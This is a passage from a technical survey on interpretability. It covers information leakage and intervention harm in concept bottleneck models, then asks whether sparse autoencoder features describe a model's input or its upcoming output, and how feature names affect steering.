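$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target curve has the same width and is centred on $m_i$, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. For two bell curves of equal width, the penalty simplifies to a squared distance:

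$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\,\big(\mu_i(x) - m_i\big)^2$$

Suppose the two patients with high-grade tumours have feature means of 5 and 2. Both values clearly indicate a high grade, so the concept loss is low for both patients, but the penalties are 2.0 and 0.5. Both penalties are zero only if both means equal 3, and then the final stage can't use the feature to distinguish who needs chemotherapy.

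The label loss still pulls the two means apart, and the penalty pulls them back. With a linear final stage that gives the feature a weight of $w$, the gap settles at no more than about $w/\gamma$. For $w = 1$, the gap can reach about 10 at $\gamma = 0.1$ but only about 0.1 at $\gamma = 10$, which is small compared with the noise. Increasing $w$ wouldn't help much, because it amplifies the noise as well.

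The next table shows the results. "Leaked" is the percentage of uncertainty about uncovered properties that the features remove. The other columns give label accuracy in percent.

| Model | MPI3D, leaked | MPI3D, accuracy | 3D shapes, leaked | 3D shapes, accuracy | Birds, leaked | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal, low $\gamma$ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
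| Minimal, medium $\gamma$ | 6.7 | 46.0 | 0.2 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, high $\gamma$ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On the synthetic images, a high $\gamma$ removes the leak completely, but also most of the accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop shouldn't count against the method. Their argument is reasonable, because two other kinds of bottleneck, which pass only sampled yes-or-no values to the final stage, reached 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on the 3D shapes. That seems to be about as much as these concepts can explain, so the ordinary bottleneck must have used other information to reach 100%.

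By the same reasoning, the low-$\gamma$ model on the 3D shapes leaks more than its reported 2.5%. The label is the object's shape, one of four, and the concepts alone allow an accuracy of about 30%. The model gets every shape right, so it must be encoding shape in features named after other properties. The 2.5% figure doesn't include this because it covers only the colours of the floor and wall.

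The leak is harder to remove with photographs. On the birds, the highest $\gamma$ reduces the leak from 3.8% to 2.4%, a difference about as large as the measurement uncertainty, and lowers label accuracy by four points and concept accuracy by half a point. On CIFAR-10, it reduces the leak only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is difficult to remove completely when images vary a lot.

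The penalty reliably removes information that the label doesn't need. Ordinary bottlenecks kept some of it. Their features reduced uncertainty about an object's vertical position by 7% on MPI3D and about orientation by 21% in the 3D shapes, although neither affects the label. Even the lowest $\gamma$ brought both figures to zero, since no other loss term opposed the removal.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises the total information between the input and the concept features, instead of only the excess. In a soft joint model of the birds, this more than halved the oracle impurity score and raised accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%. These results are weak evidence that the penalty remedies leakage without lowering accuracy, because the impurity score ignores the label and so can't show that label leakage fell. The paper's own analysis also found that the ordinary bottlenecks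 compressed the input more than the penalised ones did. The penalty is supposed to do the opposite, so the proposed mechanism doesn't explain the gains, even if they are real.

### When concepts are missing

Leaking helps a model predict the label more when the concept set is incomplete, whatever form the features take. Parisini and colleagues removed some concepts from five datasets and trained soft bottlenecks at three levels of supervision. The models with missing concepts leaked more in 14 of the 15 combinations. The table shows how accurately a final stage could predict the label from the true values of the concepts.

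| Dataset | All concepts | Reduced set | Concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 100% | 78.6% | 2 of 3 |
| Flat shapes | 100% | 74.9% | 3 of 5 |
| 3D shapes | 100% | 65.5% | 4 of 6 |
| Birds | 100% | 83.6% | 22 of 112 |
| Skin lesions | 99.9% | 84.0% | 10 of 18 |

With weak supervision, the bottlenecks stayed about as accurate as before, which means leaked information was making up for the missing concepts. Accuracy fell with strong supervision, so a designer who can't add the missing concepts has to accept lower accuracy or supply the information another way.

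The usual approach is to add a residual channel, a set of unnamed features meant to capture whatever the named ones lack. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in their experiment with the numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, where the bottleneck had features for the signs of $x$ and $y$ only. They added one unnamed feature and measured how well it detected whether $z$ was positive. The AUROC was 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that the feature did not consistently align with the missing concept.

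The features may detect the concept better than that average suggests. An unnamed feature has no fixed direction, so one that detects the concept perfectly could be high whenever $z$ is negative and have an AUROC near 0. If ±0.4 is a standard deviation, the AUROC in a typical run was about 0.4 above or below 0.5, the value for guessing.

Without the extra feature, the named features detected the sign of $z$ with an AUROC of about 0.75. With it, the AUROC fell to 0.68 and 0.69, close to the 0.64 and 0.66 in a model that had all three concepts. The extra feature therefore seems to have removed much of the leakage that the missing concept caused, but it left the leakage that joint training causes even with a complete set of concepts.

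The gain in accuracy can be large. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on 22 of the bird concepts. An independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of the species, while a model with 500 additional unnamed features identified 73.3%, and both detected the named concepts about equally well. Parisini and colleagues identified 83.6% of the species from the true values of a concept set of the same size, so many of the independent model's errors probably come from wrongly predicted concepts rather than missing ones.

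The final stage may rely on the 500 unnamed features and ignore the 22 named ones. Models of this kind barely respond to corrections of the named features if they train only on the usual joint loss. Espinosa Zarlenga's model had an additional loss term that penalized its errors after the named features were set to their true values, and this made it respond to corrections again. However, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the same term doesn't reliably prevent harm when someone corrects only some of the concepts.

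### A final stage that is too simple

A complete concept set can still leak if the final stage can't compute the label from it. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head gets at most three of the four cases right from the true values. Joint training can solve the problem by bending the scores:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
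|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | negative | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| absent | present | positive | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| present | absent | positive | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| present | present | negative | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The encoder has done the calculation that the linear head couldn't do, so the head now only has to check whether the sum exceeds 1.3. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%, but each score now depends partly on the other concept.

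Parisini and colleagues tested this by changing the labels in three synthetic datasets so that a linear head would no longer be enough. A linear head trained on the true concepts reached 68.7% on the numbers, 80.7% on the flat shapes and 85.9% on the 3D shapes. Leakage rose in seven of nine cases, and strong concept supervision generally didn't make up for it.

The result for the numbers is puzzling, because a linear head can compute the published label formula exactly. The label is positive when $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 - c_1c_2 \ge 2$. Since $c_1 + c_2 - c_1c_2$ is "concept 1 OR concept 2", the rule requires concept 3 and at least one of the other two, which is equivalent to $c_1 + c_2 + 2c_3 \ge 3$. The 68.7% must have some other cause, perhaps a difference between the formula and the code, and the two image datasets are better evidence.

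The remedy is to replace the linear head with a more flexible final stage. This does not reduce accuracy, but people can no longer read each concept's contribution as a value times a weight. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how badly the linear head fits.

A missing concept and an overly simple head both cause low accuracy or high leakage, but they need different remedies. Parisini and colleagues suggest telling them apart before building a bottleneck by training several heads on the true concepts. If a linear head fails and a flexible one succeeds, the linear head is too simple. If even the flexible heads fail, concepts are missing, and Parisini and colleagues consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based approach without further annotations.

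This test is only as good as the concept labels. On the bird data, a linear head trained on the species-wide labels passes almost perfectly, so a designer would conclude that nothing was missing. But the annotations of individual photographs identify the species far less reliably.

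## Does correcting a concept still correct the decision?

A designer with an incomplete concept set must accept either lower accuracy or leakage, where features carry more information than their names suggest. Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga defends it, arguing that a very inaccurate model is impractical and that leakage need not stop people from correcting a model's concepts.

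### The case for benign leakage

The defence of leakage starts from the fact that concept sets are rarely complete. Annotations are expensive, designers can't foresee every concept a task will need, and bottlenecks with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. When the set is incomplete, the input contains information about the label that the true concepts lack, so $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$. A model can use this information only if the information reaches the final stage outside the true concept values, which is leakage by definition.

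Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each feature $\hat C_i$ has a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention overwrites and a part $R_i$ that it leaves alone, and let $R$ stand for all the untouched parts together. The conditions are

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{localisation:}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

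where the subscript $-i$ means "all except $i$".

A biopsy model might have grade as a named concept, along with some unnamed features. Sufficiency requires the unnamed features to contain everything the image reveals about the treatment beyond grade, such as signs of spread. Localisation requires the grade score to add as much information about the treatment as the true grade does. If the unnamed features also contained the grade, the score would add almost nothing, and correcting it might barely change the recommendation.

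Both conditions concern the features, but the model's response to a correction also depends on its final stage, which might ignore the grade score. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore presents benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is both accurate and correctable.

### Training on the corrected concepts

The proposed remedy is the loss term that made the model with 500 unnamed features respond to corrections again. This endpoint objective measures the error on the label after every named concept has received its true value:

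$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(c, r),\, y)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the list of true concepts and $r$ is the unnamed features. Training becomes a form of independent training when this term has a very large weight.

Minimising this loss also maximises sufficiency. For given features, the lowest logarithmic loss that any final stage can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

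The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising the second. The proof assumes that a correction replaces exactly the concept part of each feature and that the final stage is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction.

Localisation has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training tends to find simple solutions, and that reading the grade from the place where corrections arrive is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. One supporting experiment treated 22 neurons of an ordinary network as if they were bird concepts and trained the network with the endpoint objective but no concept loss. The network became responsive to corrections, and the neurons detected their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81.

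On the same 22 bird concepts, two other leaky designs also barely responded to corrections until training included the endpoint objective. One was a joint bottleneck with raw scores, and the other was a concept embedding model trained without random corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the model with 500 unnamed features and in an independent bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random seed. Without the endpoint objective, the overlap was 2.01. So the objective makes the final stage weight the named concepts much as an independent bottleneck does, but the overlap doesn't measure how much of the decision those concepts account for. For example, if features range from 0 to 1, five weights of 2 can contribute at most 10 to a score, while 500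 weights of 0.1 can contribute 50.

In a hard bottleneck, the concepts fully account for the model's output even if they don't fully describe the species, and a person checking the model may want exactly that account. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore goes too far in arguing that a model without leakage explains its predictions no better than one with leakage because its concepts are incomplete too.

### When any overwriting does damage

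The defence works best when a correction leaves the leaked information in place. In an ordinary bottleneck, each feature is a single number, so correcting it erases any other information it carried. Espinosa Zarlenga saw this on animal photographs using only 9 of the 85 concepts. Joint bottlenecks, trained with the endpoint objective, were more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but their accuracy fell with the first corrections.

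*Measuring What Matters* found much larger losses on its robot images. The table shows accuracy before and after replacing uncertain concept scores with true values. The first two rows are results for a standard bottleneck, and the others are for LF-CBM.

| Concepts | No correction | At most one | All uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Those people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
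| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

With CLIP's labels, correcting one concept per robot to its true value lowered accuracy by 11 points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers instead put in the model's own yes-or-no answers, which suggests that leakage, not the corrections themselves, caused the drop.

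### A true correction that makes the decision worse

In October 2026, four months after the defence appeared, Verghese and colleagues published a reply, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal R_S - \mathcal R_\varnothing$$

where $\mathcal R_S$ is the model's average loss after the concepts in $S$ receive their true values, and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is its average loss with no correction. The unnamed features keep their old values. A correction is harmful if $\eta(S)$ is positive.

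Their Theorem 1 shows that correcting a concept can do harm even when sufficiency is nearly perfect and localisation is perfect. For any error rate $p$ below one half and any positive number $n$, there is a model whose concept is wrong with probability $p$, whose localisation is exact, and whose sufficiency falls short of perfect by only the entropy of $p$. Correcting the concept in that model raises the expected squared error by at least $np$. A small enough $p$ therefore brings sufficiency arbitrarily close to perfect, and a large enough $n$ still makes the harm arbitrarily large.

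The proof builds such a model, and a medical version of it is easy to follow. Let $C$ be 1 for a high-grade tumour and $U$ be 1 if the cancer has spread, each with probability one half and independently. The right intensity of treatment is $Y = C + 3U$. Grade is a named concept, and spread is not. The model has one unnamed feature $Z$, which is 1 if spread differs from the grade *score* and 0 if they match. The final stage works out the spread by comparing the two:

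$$f(\hat c, z) = \hat c + 3\,(\hat c \oplus z)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. This code recovers the spread correctly even when the grade score is wrong, because $Z$ refers to the same wrong score. Correcting the score breaks the code. These are the four kinds of patient whose grade the model got wrong:

| True grade | Spread | Right intensity | Grade score | $Z$ | Output before | Output after correction |
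|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | no | 0 | high | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| low | yes | 3 | high | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| high | no | 1 | low | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| high | yes | 4 | low | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In every row, the error grows from 1 to 3, and its square from 1 to 9. If the model misjudges 5% of grades, the average squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.45. The general proof replaces 3 with $b = \sqrt{n+1}$, so the harm is $(b^2 - 1)p = np$.

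Localisation does not detect this because it compares only amounts of information, not their content. The true grade carries one bit about the treatment, and the grade score adds one bit to what $Z$ reveals, but the final stage also needs that score to decode the spread. Sufficiency falls short by 0.29 bits because $Z$ combined with the true grade gives the wrong spread for 5% of patients.

The harm can be arbitrarily large only in absolute terms. Raising $b$ increases the harm, but it also increases the variance of the label, which is $(1 + b^2)/4$. As a fraction of that variance, the harm is always below $4p$, which is 20% when the error rate $p$ is 5%.

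We can also conclude little about the endpoint objective from the theorem, because the final stage was never trained on corrected concepts. Had it been, training would have favoured storing the spread directly in $Z$, and every correction would then have given the right intensity. Theorem 1 proves that the two conditions can't guarantee safe corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga had largely conceded. Experiments are needed to determine whether the training objective can guarantee them.

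### Correcting only some of the concepts

The endpoint objective evaluates the model after someone has corrected every concept, which people seldom do. A concept bottleneck model for classifying birds has 112 concepts, and *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) cites a finding that people prefer to see no more than 32. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish endpoint harm, which occurs after all concepts are corrected, from partial harm, which occurs after only some are.

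Correcting only some of the concepts can do harm even without leakage. Suppose grade and spread are both named concepts, and a patient needs chemotherapy if the tumour is high-grade or has spread. One patient has a high-grade tumour that has not spread, but the model predicts a low-grade tumour that has spread. It recommends chemotherapy, which happens to be right. If a doctor corrects only the spread, the concepts then describe a low-grade tumour that has not spread, and the recommendation changes to surgery alone. Correcting the grade as well would restore chemotherapy. The endpoint loss for this patient can be practically zero throughout.

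To discourage such steps, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic objective, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss on a training example:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example with the concepts in $S$ corrected, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. During training, the researchers sample a few of these steps at random, anywhere from the first correction to the last. The penalty can change the final stage and the unnamed features, but the researchers block it from changing the concept predictions.

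The first test of both objectives used synthetic data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones, and checked all 120 orders in which the named concepts could be corrected. Without either objective, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The endpoint objective removed the harm at the end of the sequence but left some at intermediate steps. Adding the monotonic objective cut the largest intermediate harm by up to 99.7%. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders both increased as the label depended more on hidden concepts.

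The experiment on bird photographs used 80 different sets of 50 concepts, 32 unnamed features per model, and 512 random orders of correction. Without either objective, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint objective, correcting them lowered it by 0.0019. The next table shows what happened before all 50 concepts were corrected.

| Training | Largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful state | Accuracy without corrections |
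|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint objective | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| Endpoint and monotonic objectives | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

An order counts as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point exceeds its starting value by more than 0.00000001, so the percentages of harmful orders make the problem look worse than it is. The result still shows that good behaviour after full correction does not carry over to partial correction, and that half of the orders cause some harm along the way even with the penalty.

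### Less harm, or just less response?

A model can satisfy the monotonic penalty by making its decisions depend very little on the concepts. In the chemotherapy example, correcting the spread can't make the recommendation much worse if the spread hardly affects it. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of effect explains much of the improvement on the bird data.

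They repeated the comparison on 80 newly drawn concept sets and recorded the loss as well as the harm. The penalty again reduced the largest partial harm in all 80 sets. But the loss also rose in all 80, by about 0.005 after they recalibrated each model's confidence, and nearly all of this increase was present before any concepts were corrected. Harm measures the change from the uncorrected prediction, so making that prediction worse makes the harm look smaller.

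Lai and colleagues then gave models with and without the penalty the same starting predictions. With the penalty, single corrections did only 8.5% as much harm, but also only 9.3% as much good. In the jointly trained models, simply multiplying the endpoint model's response to corrections by a single number, typically 0.13, matched the penalty's largest partial harm and gave a lower loss before, during and after correction. The penalised models' one advantage was that they showed some harm in 45% of orders, compared with 61%.

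Part of the problem is that the penalty acts on individual examples, while harm is measured as an average. A correction that lowers the loss on most bird images will still raise it on a few, so the penalty discourages that correction. After training, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from steps that lowered the average loss.

These effects are all small compared with the uncorrected loss of about 0.74 in the experiment with shared starting predictions. A lighter penalty may also be worth using. With a weight of 3 instead of 100, Lai and colleagues got 28% of the reduction in harm with no increase in the loss after partial corrections.

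The trade-off was larger in breast ultrasound, where one model was trained to minimise the average loss over different sets of corrections and another to minimise the worst-case loss. Starting from the same predictions, the worst-case model did less harm in all 21 comparisons, but its benefit fell by more than its harm did. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073. However, both models predicted concepts poorly, and it was unclear whether the worst-case model was worse overall for patients whose concepts were mostly right before correction.

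### Updating what the correction leaves behind

Theorem 1 depends on $Z$ keeping its old value after the grade changes. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let corrections update the unnamed features too. Their model predicts a joint bell curve for the raw concept scores $z_c$ and the raw unnamed features $z_r$. When someone corrects the concepts, the expected value of the unnamed features moves from $\mu_r$ to

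$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the predicted mean of the concept scores and the matrices $\Sigma$ describe how the quantities vary together. In the medical example, $Z$ equals the grade score for patients without spread and is its opposite for the others, so a useful update has to go in different directions for different patients. The model can represent this, because it computes the matrices separately for each input.

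With 22 bird concepts and 20 unnamed features, the model identified species with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without unnamed features. Correcting all the concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. But the updates alone didn't keep the model correctable. With 500 unnamed features and no endpoint objective, corrections barely changed accuracy, and adding the objective made accuracy respond to corrections again. The main comparisons vary the training loss and the number of unnamed features but not the update itself, so they don't show how much the update contributes.

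### When the person is wrong

All of the harm above comes from accurate corrections, but people also make mistakes. A model that responds strongly to accurate corrections will also respond strongly to wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that, on the bird data, models whose decisions depended more on the bottleneck gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones.

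In *Measuring What Matters*, a simulated expert who was right about 80% of the time raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% by checking at most one concept per robot. When the expert checked every uncertain concept, accuracy rose only to 86.0%. A language model that was about as accurate overall as the expert lowered accuracy slightly, from 84.5% to 83.9%, because its mistakes were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting.

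Studies with real users also have mixed results. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. Bottlenecks helped people decide more accurately only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people actively experimented with changing them.

### What both sides accept

Espinosa Zarlenga and Verghese, each writing with colleagues, agree that real concept sets are usually incomplete and that a strict bottleneck then loses too much accuracy. They also agree that leakage can make a model unresponsive to corrections, and that training on fully corrected concepts counters this effectively. The later paper keeps that training objective and adds a second one.

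They also judge leakage by what happens when someone corrects the model, so a leakage score alone can't show whether the leakage is benign. Verghese and colleagues extend the test to every partial correction an overseer might make. Lai and colleagues' findings suggest also reporting the loss before and after each correction, since a model whose output doesn't change when an overseer corrects it would have no intervention harm.

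## Do sparse autoencoder features describe the input or the coming output?

People name a sparse autoencoder's features only after training, so there is no annotated concept to measure leakage against. The names can still mislead, because a feature that seems to describe the text may instead represent the word the model is about to write.

### The two ends of a feature

Written out for a single feature $i$, the autoencoder's equations are

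$$a_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of directions, one that reads from the network and one that writes into it. The encoder direction $e_i$ determines which activations switch the feature on. The decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activations while it is on. The standard training loss, $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$, has no term for words, concepts or labels.

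The two directions are often similar, but the texts that activate a feature can still differ in meaning from the outputs it promotes. This is because the layers before the autoencoder determine which texts put the direction $d_i$ into $h$, while the layers after it determine how that direction affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

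Both ends can be compared with the model's vocabulary without running any text through the model:

$$\text{input tokens: } W_E\, e_i \qquad\qquad \text{output tokens: } W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)$$

$W_E$ holds each token's starting vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Norm is the rescaling the model applies just before $W_U$. Researchers call the calculation for output tokens the logit lens. It skips the layers between the autoencoder and the output, so it works best for features near the end of the network.

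### Names from the input, names from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of having a language model name a feature. The usual method gives the naming model the texts that activate the feature most. The other two start from the output. One gives the naming model the tokens from the logit lens, and the other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the naming model the tokens whose scores changed most.

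They tested the resulting descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the description was right and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random others while the model continued neutral prompts. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

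The usual descriptions, which are based on activating texts, generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test. In the output test for features of the vector that runs through the layers of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, the judge picked the right texts 49.2% of the time with these descriptions and 56.5% with ones based on the logit lens. Combining the methods improved results on both tests. None of these figures is high, and the researchers acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy.

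Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature activated on references to political events and milestones but promoted words for units of time, such as days and weeks. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

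A name based on activating texts also depends on which texts someone searched. In some Gemma-2 autoencoders, up to 29% of the features are "dead", meaning that no text in the reference collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for such features based on the tokens they promote, and these prompts activated 62% of the dead features of the running vector. In most cases, the prompt needed only a single token after the marker that opens a text.

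### From the current word to the next one

How closely a feature follows the input or the output depends on its depth in the network. Arad and colleagues measured this with two scores. Let $\ell$ be the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens, and $T$ the tokens on which it activates most strongly in a large collection of texts. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

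For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look up the best-ranked token from $\ell$. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Two features of Gemma-2 2B show the contrast.

| | Feature in layer 8 | Feature in layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
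| Top logit-lens tokens | forms of "primary" | forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text when strongly amplified | mostly "school", repeated | "hair", repeated |

The layer 8 feature responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it makes the model continue as if it had just read that word, so it writes "school". The layer 22 feature did not peak on "hair" in any of the sampled texts, but amplifying it makes "hair" by far the most likely next word. With moderate amplification, the model continues "She saw" with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

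Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features per layer in two sizes of Gemma-2. In the first half of the network, input scores were mostly high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, but they may still respond to the input, because the input score only counts matches between the tokens that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. A feature that detected sarcasm perfectly could still score zero.

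Liu and Deng's results suggest that part of this pattern is specific to Gemma-2, which uses the same matrix for $W_E$ and $W_U$. An early feature that encodes the current word can therefore show up in the logit lens as that word. Llama-3.1 8B has separate matrices, so the input and output ends can be told apart. Liu and Deng counted the features whose top tokens are close variants of one word, such as "http" and "HTTPS". At the output end, these features are almost absent from Llama's early layers and make up more than half of the features in its last layer, whereas at the input end they are common in the first layers and nearly gone a third of the way through the network.

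These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by inspecting features, but the trend with depth barely changed when they moved the cut-offs. They also tested the output names by switching features off. In Gemma-2 9B and Llama, removing a feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. If the other scores stay the same, that changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2 to 1,200. Removing an unrelated feature of similar size changed the same token's score by 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison confirms that the output names fit, though the unrelated features may still affect other tokens.

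Some sparse autoencoder features direct attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions in the text. Liu and Deng identified features whose decoder directions should make a position attend to particular information, or attract attention from later positions. Removing such a feature usually changed the next layer's attention far more than removing a matched feature. These features can therefore be important to the model without representing any word in the input or the coming output.

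The shift towards the next word occurs because, after the last layer, a language model uses the vector at each position only to score the next token. The vector needs to contain information about that token, so information about the text that no longer affects the score is useless there. An autoencoder that rebuilds the vector accurately must therefore have features for the next token. "About to write hair" would be a correct name for such a feature. It becomes an output detector in the sense used here only if someone names it "text about hair". The feature follows the model's output more closely than it follows that label, because it is active when the model expects "hair" even if the text continues with "eyes".

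Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a language model's neurons with more interpretable features and graphs how they influence each other and the output. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In such graphs, Anthropic's researchers name some features after the output they promote. For instance, when the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one group of features represents "Texas", and they call another group "say Austin". The word "say" makes clear that the name describes what the features promote rather than what activates them.

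### Features that promote a different word each time

A name like "say Austin" assumes that the feature has the same effect wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested that assumption in Gemma-2 2B with three kinds of autoencoder. They removed the same feature in up to 64 different texts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Each change is a vector. After scaling every vector to length 1, they computed the average similarity between pairs:

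$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If removing the feature lowers only "hair" in every text, all the vectors are identical and $C = 1$. If it lowers only "apple" in half the texts and only "car" in the other half, the vectors from different halves are perpendicular, and $C$ is about one half. If it lowers a different word in every text, $C$ is zero.

The researchers expected the answer to depend on a feature's role. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. They looked for pointer-like features in four tasks that require such operations, selecting features active in at least 90% of the prompts.

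The selected features clearly affected the output. In one task, the model had to find the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine selected features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But the effects of individual features seldom had a stable direction. Of 239 pointer-like features, 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for, 74 had diffuse effects, and only three had a single consistent direction. One would expect this of features that help with copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise different scores.

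Value-like features had more orderly effects, but these too rarely followed a single direction. Of the 10,632 features active in enough texts to assess, only 25 had effects in a single direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the autoencoder, had effects confined to a few directions. For example, removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

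All of these measurements come from layer 12 of 26, before the depth at which Arad and colleagues found that output scores rise, so features like the one for "hair" could still have consistent effects near the end of the network. The measurements show that a feature can strongly affect the output without standing for any particular output, so "describes the input" and "describes the coming word" aren't the only possibilities.

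### Turning a feature up

People often want to steer a model by amplifying a named feature until its concept appears in the text. If features are named from the texts that activate them, people may pick an input feature, such as the one for "primary". Arad and colleagues therefore propose discarding features with low output scores before steering. They tested this on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

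| Steering method, Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain over the original AxBench result. The gain over their own unfiltered run is 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose features fail the test, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts. The filter seems to help, but prompting the model is still about twice as effective.

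Adding more features isn't a reliable way to close the gap. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked features with several methods and steered with the top $k$. Steering didn't improve steadily as $k$ grew under any of the methods, because features with little or the opposite effect eventually outweighed the useful ones.

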